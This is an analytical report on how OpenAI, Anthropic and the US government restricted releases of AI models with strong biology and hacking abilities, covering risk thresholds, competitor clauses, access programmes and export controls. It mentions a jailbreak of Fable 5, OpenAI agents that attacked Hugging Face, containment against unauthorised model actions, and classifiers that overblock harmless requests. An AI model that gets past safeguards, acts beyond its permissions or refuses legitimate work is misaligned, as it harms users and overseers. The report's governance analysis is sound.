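The rules are harder to apply when tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the High threshold in biology, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High.

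That decision put the High safeguards into effect. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous biological requests, ran classifiers and monitors on its conversations, and set up procedures for suspicious accounts. It then released the agent to paying subscribers. Customers could still use nearly all of the product. The restrictions mainly affected people asking about a narrow part of biology, some of whom had good reasons to ask.

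This precaution cost little, so it was easy to defend without proof that the agent was dangerous. If the agent turned out to be harmless, OpenAI would have inconvenienced some biologists and spent money on classifiers it would soon need for a stronger model.

A precautionary rating makes the label less informative. "High" can now mean that OpenAI has shown that a model helps novices, or only that it couldn't show the opposite. The number of High models therefore partly reflects the limits of the tests, not just the growth of biological danger. But OpenAI didn't rate every model High. It judged gpt-oss, released a month later, to be below that level.

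Anthropic made a similar judgement about Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its assessment, Anthropic found that the model had "likely" crossed CB-1 and that it could save even experts substantial time by giving them specific, usable information. As the policy requires, Anthropic then used classifiers, controlled exemptions, a bug bounty and protection of the weights. With these safeguards in place, it rated the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

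The CB-1 finding can't explain why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic was concerned about hacking, and none of the four thresholds in its policy covers cyberattacks. It made its best-known restriction through a judgement outside its threshold system. That reflects well on the company's caution, but it means outsiders can't use the policy to predict when Anthropic will restrict a model over hacking concerns, or when it will stop doing so.

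### If a competitor releases first

OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's test for novel weapons uses a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a developer can't avoid a threshold by pointing out that its model is only slightly better than last year's. The fixed baselines also make the 2025 laboratory trial, whose control group had no AI models, more relevant than it first appeared.

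The drawback of a threshold is that a model can cross it without giving adversaries anything they don't already have. Developers have dealt with this by adding clauses about competitors, which make marginal risk part of the release decision again.

Fortune reported that OpenAI's old rules barred the release of any model the company rated above "medium risk". The 2025 framework allows it to release models rated High with safeguards, and OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, acknowledge publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

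Anthropic went further in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3 replaced this with narrower commitments. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

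Both promises apply only to models that could automate AI research, so a model that crossed only the CB-2 threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but hasn't promised to. The usual state of the industry, with several companies close together and at least one careless, meets neither condition.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

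In the earlier example, a model that helped with construction raised the expected number of attacks from 1.35 to 4.05 a year. If a rival has already published such a model as a free download, a second developer prevents none of those attacks by withholding its own version, and its customers lose the use of it.

Suppose instead that three developers finish such models in the same month, and nobody has released one yet. Each expects the other two to release, so each calculates that its own release adds no attacks. All three release, and the number of attacks rises by 2.7 a year. No developer's marginal-risk analysis includes those attacks, although they would have been prevented if all three had waited.

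A clause is much safer if only an actual release can trigger it. OpenAI's clause works this way, so the three developers couldn't all use it to justify releasing first. Anthropic's wording leaves more room for prediction, because it refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" and calls for comparing competitors with its future models as well as its current ones. Whether a rival's release is unavoidable may depend on what Anthropic does, since the rival is watching Anthropic too.

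One careless company is enough to trigger even a strict clause, and every other developer then has grounds to relax. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than that company limits how far it would go, but being better than the worst competitor isn't a demanding standard.

The argument that a release adds no risk because a rival already has a comparable model is only really sound when adversaries can use an equally capable model freely, which usually means an open-weight model. If the rival's model is on a server behind good safeguards, a second one still adds risk because it gives the adversary another chance. Suppose an adversary has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one model. With two equally guarded models, the chance of getting past at least one rises to 36%, and with five it is 67%. These figures assume that success with each model is independent, but in practice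 a trick that works on one model often works on others, so the real increase would be smaller, though not zero.

Anthropic sets demanding conditions for using this argument. If it relies on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it has to explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits its release would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the normal shareholder structure, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the overall risk. This disclosure is valuable because it lets readers add up the risks that each company leaves out when it counts only its marginal contribution.

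### What outside graders found

SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues work, graded companies' risk management in July 2025. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and rated none of them better than "weak". SaferAI also builds numerical risk models, so it may have been hard on policies that express most of their thresholds in words. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a safety index that covered much more than these frameworks. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Both sets of grades are older than Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's third version, so they are better evidence of the general standard than of how the companies rank now.

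*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a more specific criticism when OpenAI published the framework. It found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a *level of assurance*, or how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. It therefore concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right. Under a rule to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, OpenAI's leaders could accept safeguards that stop 90% of dangerous requests or reject safeguards that stop 99%, depending on what they thought was enough. Two honest people could therefore apply the rule to the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

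Checking whether a company followed its procedures is easier. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the lapses it found in the first year of its policy. One round of evaluations finished three days late. More seriously, some tests omitted basic methods of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. This could have made a model look less dangerous than it was, though Anthropic judged the risk low.

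Under the current policy, Anthropic hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Other outside experts may assess a Risk Report's reasoning, but the policy requires this in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Anthropic could therefore find that a model had crossed CB-2 without any outsider having to examine the reasoning behind that finding.

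### What the law makes developers write down

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test for them and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks when they release a new frontier model. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars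 of damage, so a poisoning that killed 200 people could meet the act's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code asks for more detail about misuse. Signatories write scenarios for each serious risk, define tiers of risk, state in advance how much risk they would accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They have to consider weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Neither the Code nor the Californian act says how capable a model has to be before a developer must restrict it. Developers set those thresholds themselves, but a regulator can ask whether they kept to them.

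In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit these requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

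## Two restricted releases: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a new model because it was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to chosen partners. OpenAI issued a warning about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and began releasing it four weeks later, keeping its strongest cyber abilities for vetted users.

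Both decisions depended on the difference between finding a flaw and using it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a *zero-day* is a vulnerability the developer doesn't yet know about. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic withheld the model largely for this reason. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release, and it states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

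*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for software flaws. Anthropic gave the model a project's entire source code on an isolated machine, without telling it where to look. The model first ranked the files by how likely each was to contain a serious flaw. Separate copies then worked down the list, reading the code and running the program to check suspected flaws, and another copy discarded trivial reports.

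One search found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but no one could have known in advance which run would find it, so an attacker would have had to pay for the whole search. A criminal group could easily afford that, though it would be a lot of money for a hobbyist.

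The model's exploits worried Anthropic more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls them one of the main reasons for the careful rollout. In one test, the researchers gave models a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to build exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

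That number makes the model look more versatile than it was. Almost every success used the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. When the researchers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It used four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 used only one, unreliably. Carlini and colleagues also report a separate browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox. But when outside testers put the model in a properly configured, fully patched sandbox, it found no new way out.

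### The adversaries and the safeguards

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions state-sponsored attacks from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, as well as smaller attacks on hospitals and schools. It estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year.

The announcement contains less about which of these adversaries would gain most. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by the morning. This suggests that the uplift would be largest for the many people with some technical ability but no security expertise, and smaller for states, which already employ skilled hackers. But this is an anecdote, and it doesn't show how many more attacks a general release would have caused.

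As in biology, legitimate users and attackers often make the same requests. Anthropic's classifiers sort cyber requests into three groups. The first, such as developing a computer worm, almost never has an innocent purpose. The second, such as developing an exploit, has some innocent uses but could do great harm. The third, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is mostly harmless. Security teams need to make requests in the second and third groups, so for its partners Anthropic monitored all three and blocked none. The restriction therefore relied on vetting. If a partner's employee had made a malicious request, the classifiers could have alerted Anthropic but wouldn't have blocked it.

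A public release of Claude Mythos Preview would have needed safeguards that could block serious misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to do this. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said much the same on 2 June. But on 9 June Anthropic announced Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos class of models.

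The explanation seems to be that Fable 5 had a blunter safeguard than Anthropic wanted. It blocked dual-use cyber work in general, so it didn't have to tell defenders from attackers. The main obstacle in April may therefore have been that an effective safeguard would also have stopped defenders, rather than that no safeguard could stop attackers. Anthropic may also have needed the two months to make even a blunt block reliable. But if it could have built one sooner, it could have released the model publicly with cyber work blocked and given its partners an unblocked version, which is roughly what it does now.

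### The partners

Eleven outside organisations joined Anthropic at the launch. Seven were large technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), and two were security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

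On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many of the new organisations worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, which had little representation in the first group. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

It expected this to give defenders time to find and fix the most dangerous flaws before other developers released similar models. In June, Anthropic predicted that those releases would happen within 6 to 12 months.

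A head start depends on keeping everyone else out. Neither the May update nor the June one mentions whether anyone outside the programme had gained access to the model. That omission matters because the chance of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic made the new partners meet its security requirements before giving them access. It can also cut off an intruder who is using the model on its servers, but not one who has stolen the weights.

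### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It published more detail about these:

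| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessing. The 530 reported flaws aren't all drawn from the 1,094 above, because they include some that maintainers had asked to see before anyone checked them.

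The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often rated flaws as more severe than they were. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. In May's much larger sample, people confirmed as serious only 62% of the flaws it had rated high or critical. The two samples may have covered different mixtures of flaws, but the later figure is the better guide to how many serious flaws there are. Anthropic used it to predict that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would prove to be serious, assuming that unchecked flaws were as likely to be serious as checked ones.

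Press coverage understated the share of flaws that developers had patched. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported that developers had patched only 97 of the 10,000. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made the same comparison and put the share at less than 1%. But the 97 patches are for open-source flaws of all severities that Anthropic reported, while the 10,000 are mainly flaws that partners found in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing the model. Maintainers had patched about 6% of the 1,596 open-source flaws reported to them, a fairer figure that the Alliance also gives.

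Even 6% is low, partly because many of the reports were recent and the software industry usually allows 90 days for a fix. Anthropic may also have missed some patches released without a public notice. But it acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

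In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic didn't say how severe these were, and a company can fix its own software much faster than a volunteer can handle a stranger's report. Still, the result suggests that a team's capacity to fix flaws often limits how much it gains from a stronger model. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

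Patches also create a risk for anyone slow to install them, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw in the old version. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned published patches into working exploits without human help, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000. Once attackers have similar models, a hospital that takes a month to install updates may be in more danger after a patch is released than before anyone knew about the flaw.

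### From partners only to trusted access

Anthropic has since loosened the restriction in stages, with an interruption ordered by the US government. On 21 August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through a scanning tool. The customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't talk to the model or ask it for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, but the protection depends on customers scanning only code they own, because a list of flaws in somebody else's software could help an attacker.

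On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three access tiers, and the Glasswing partners are moving into one called Specialized Access. There is a similar programme for life scientists.

By late 2026 the newest model in the class was Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use with safeguards on. Only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version, which costs about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

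The same page reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skills. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. In April Anthropic kept a dangerous ability from the public by withholding a model. It now sells models with at least as much of that ability and relies on classifiers to keep the public from using it.

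### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI based its restriction of Astra on its published Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had rated no earlier model above High.

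Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported three days later that OpenAI was delaying Astra because the model had "reached critical hacking abilities". That was an overstatement, because OpenAI had so far said only that it couldn't rule out the possibility. On 1 September, 25 days after the precautionary rating, OpenAI said that after more tests it now believed Astra met the threshold.

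Since that threshold names no adversary, OpenAI's case rested on what Astra could do. On 18 August OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards both because of Astra's possible rating and because OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Astra took no part in that attack. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) explains that the extra safety work was meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to improve its containment even if nobody had wanted to misuse the model, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to a threat assessment.

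OpenAI first released Astra to a limited number of customers in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that wider access would follow within days. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes mistake legitimate activity for misuse, which could interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may have to review the flagged action, while in software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops.

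A head start of a few days is too short to fix much software. In the longer term, Daybreak offers defenders models that refuse fewer requests. Many defenders had complained that leading models turned down legitimate requests, and in August OpenAI expanded the programme and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. The programme's Red tier provides models specially trained to find vulnerabilities and check exploits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

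The specialised model isn't necessarily more skilled than the general one. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as offered in Daybreak's Blue tier, performed best on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a full exploit.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November. Anthropic lists it at 61% on CyScenarioBench, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so the scores don't show which is better. The companies' policies have become similar. Both offer the public a capable model that blocks dangerous cyber work and give approved defenders a version that blocks less.

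### Were the announcements marketing?

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He has a good case. Anthropic used the announcement to tell potential customers that it had a model better at hacking than almost any human, and to tell governments that the United States and its allies needed to keep their lead in AI. It also included a price list. Almost nobody who wrote about the model could try it. Schneier found something "fishy" in the vulnerability figures and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

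Some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, and Mozilla shipped fixes for the flaws it found. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for two months, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. We can't determine Anthropic's motives from this evidence, but a restriction can be both good publicity and justified. For a release decision, whether the claims were true matters more than why Anthropic made them.

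Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so some secrecy was unavoidable. Anthropic's partial answer was to publish *hashes* of its reports, which are short codes computed from the documents. Nobody can work out a document from its hash, or later produce a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the affected developer, and readers can then check that it already had the report in April. The hashes don't show that a report is correct, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, and they cover only a few of the thousands of claimed flaws. An outside auditor with access to the full list could have answered Schneier better without making any flaw public.

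OpenAI's Critical rating is harder to check because it rests largely on the company's own evaluations. It, too, is a sign to customers that the model is powerful, and OpenAI announced it just before the launch.

### Could other models find the same flaws?

Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If weaker or open-weight models could do the same work, adversaries already had a substitute, and withholding Mythos Preview would have achieved little.

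Anthropic acknowledged from the start that publicly available models could also find serious vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found them almost everywhere they looked, including in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with the public models.

To find out whether a model is a real substitute, a replication has to test the model on whole projects. Someone who shows a small model the faulty code and asks what is wrong with it has already done the hardest part of the search. Suppose one file in a 1,000-file project contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time but also flags about 10% of the clean files. A demonstration that uses only the faulty file would show the 90% success rate but miss the roughly 100 false alarms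 in a search of the whole project, where less than 1% of the model's warnings would be real.

Critics fairly reply that a search doesn't have to accept every warning, because software can run the program and check whether it really crashes. Anthropic used such a tool, which removed almost all false alarms for the kind of flaw Anthropic concentrated on. A cheap model with a good checking system could make many more attempts for the same money. The most useful comparison would therefore be the cost per confirmed flaw when different models search the same projects.

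Anthropic ran something close to this on its own models, making one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It graded the worst crash each attempt caused on a five-level scale, where level 5 meant complete control of the program:

| | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A few at levels 3 and 4 | | 10 |

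Mythos Preview caused slightly more than twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Schneier's point therefore partly holds for finding flaws, where the older model was already useful, but much less for exploits. The table does not show how other companies' models or open-weight models would have done.

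The gap between models seems to narrow when a test gives them more information about the flaw. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known weakness from a description, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. A replication that directs a small model to the relevant code is likely to narrow the gap further. Anthropic's Firefox test also started from known crashes, so its 181 exploits aren't evidence that Mythos Preview was better at searching for flaws.

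By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April score on at least one measure, AISI's simulated company network. The premise that adversaries had no substitute for Mythos Preview was fairly strong for exploits in April, but weaker a month later.

### Who chose the defenders?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could use a model that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. Others, such as Amazon and Google, have large commercial ties to the AI industry. A public body that gave companies such an advantage would normally have to publish its criteria and hear appeals.

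Anthropic's choice makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few partners. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers benefit without using the model. Anthropic's scans of open-source software also helped organisations that weren't partners. The June expansion added suppliers to hospitals and utilities, which a company choosing partners only for profit might have left until later.

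The reasoning is weaker for software that no partner maintains. A fix to Firefox does not protect a regional hospital's own old booking system. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as had access. The verification programmes and the August scanning tool have narrowed that gap, but organisations still need staff with time to apply, run the scans and install the fixes, which the least protected organisations often lack.

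Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run large projects of this kind. Such a body could set access criteria without having a product to sell. At the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still vetted applicants to their own programmes.

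## When a government makes the assessment

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos Preview and Astra on their own judgement. In June 2026 the US government assessed two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and put export controls on them for 18 days. Anthropic responded by shutting both models off for everyone.

A government can enforce a restriction by law, but its reasoning can be even harder to check than a company's, because officials don't have to publish a system card and can classify what they know.

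### Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the case. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. In the month before launch, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

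Classifiers did much of the work. When one of them blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user gets a less capable model rather than no answer. Anthropic later published the four categories its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
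| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a *safety margin*, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some users complained that the blocks were "overly broad", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

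A wide margin can block many harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model gets a million cyber requests, of which 10,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifiers block 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the others. With a wide one, they block 99.5% and 20%. The wide margin stops 450 more harmful requests, but it also blocks about 178,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 400 for each extra harmful one. Anthropic had a similar margin for biology and later reduced it. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the classifier now blocks far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

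The line between high-risk and low-risk requests depends partly on other companies' models. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that widely available models can also find, because defenders benefit from fixing them, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The line should therefore move whenever another company releases a better model.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality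 in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

Lutnick acted after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The jailbreak is a poor explanation for including Mythos 5 in the order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied mainly on choosing its users carefully, so a Glasswing partner that wanted help with an exploit did not need a jailbreak. The partners lost their access too, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

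### What officials said, and what they left out

Press accounts differ on Lutnick's reasons. The Miami Herald (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be true if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible.

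Anthropic complained that officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A narrow jailbreak opens up something specific, rather than the wide range of harmful behaviour that a universal one does. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied on X that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". She didn't address how much an adversary would gain from the jailbreak.

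Of the five premises, the government's case was strongest on hostile intent. If Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 was right, a Chinese state-backed group had already used Claude to attack real targets. The case was much weaker on uplift and substitutes. Anthropic says its tests showed that three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could all find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. It also says every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, so if Anthropic is right, Chinese military intelligence already had a domestic substitute.

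Anthropic is an interested party, since it had a product to restore and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its post doesn't describe how it prompted the weaker models. If the testers directed them to the faulty code, the test was easier than searching a whole project. Amazon or the government could settle this by publishing the comparison without the jailbreak.

How much a minor jailbreak reveals about the rest of a model's safeguards depends on how common minor jailbreaks are. Suppose an official first gives a 10% chance that the safeguards have a serious hole. If testers would find a minor jailbreak in 90% of models with such a hole and in 60% of models without one, finding a minor jailbreak raises the chance only to about 14%. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks, and that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant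 to them. This weakens one argument a defender of the order could make, that the particular flaws were unimportant because if Amazon's researchers could get past the safeguards, a foreign intelligence service with more time might find a way to the model's dangerous abilities.

### How the controls ended

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

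By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick intervened.

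Anthropic also promised government officials earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It agreed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share threat reports before publication and provide computing power for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

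That uncertainty matters because the remedy didn't address the danger described in the letter. A better classifier doesn't help identify a Chinese or Russian officer, and foreigners could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. The government's practical concern was probably the jailbreak, and officials may have used an export control only because it was the quickest legal tool available. If so, the letter is weak evidence of what they believed about adversaries.

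While the controls were in force, members of Congress had asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, and about the technical evaluation behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 18 June 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that they believed the law required. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

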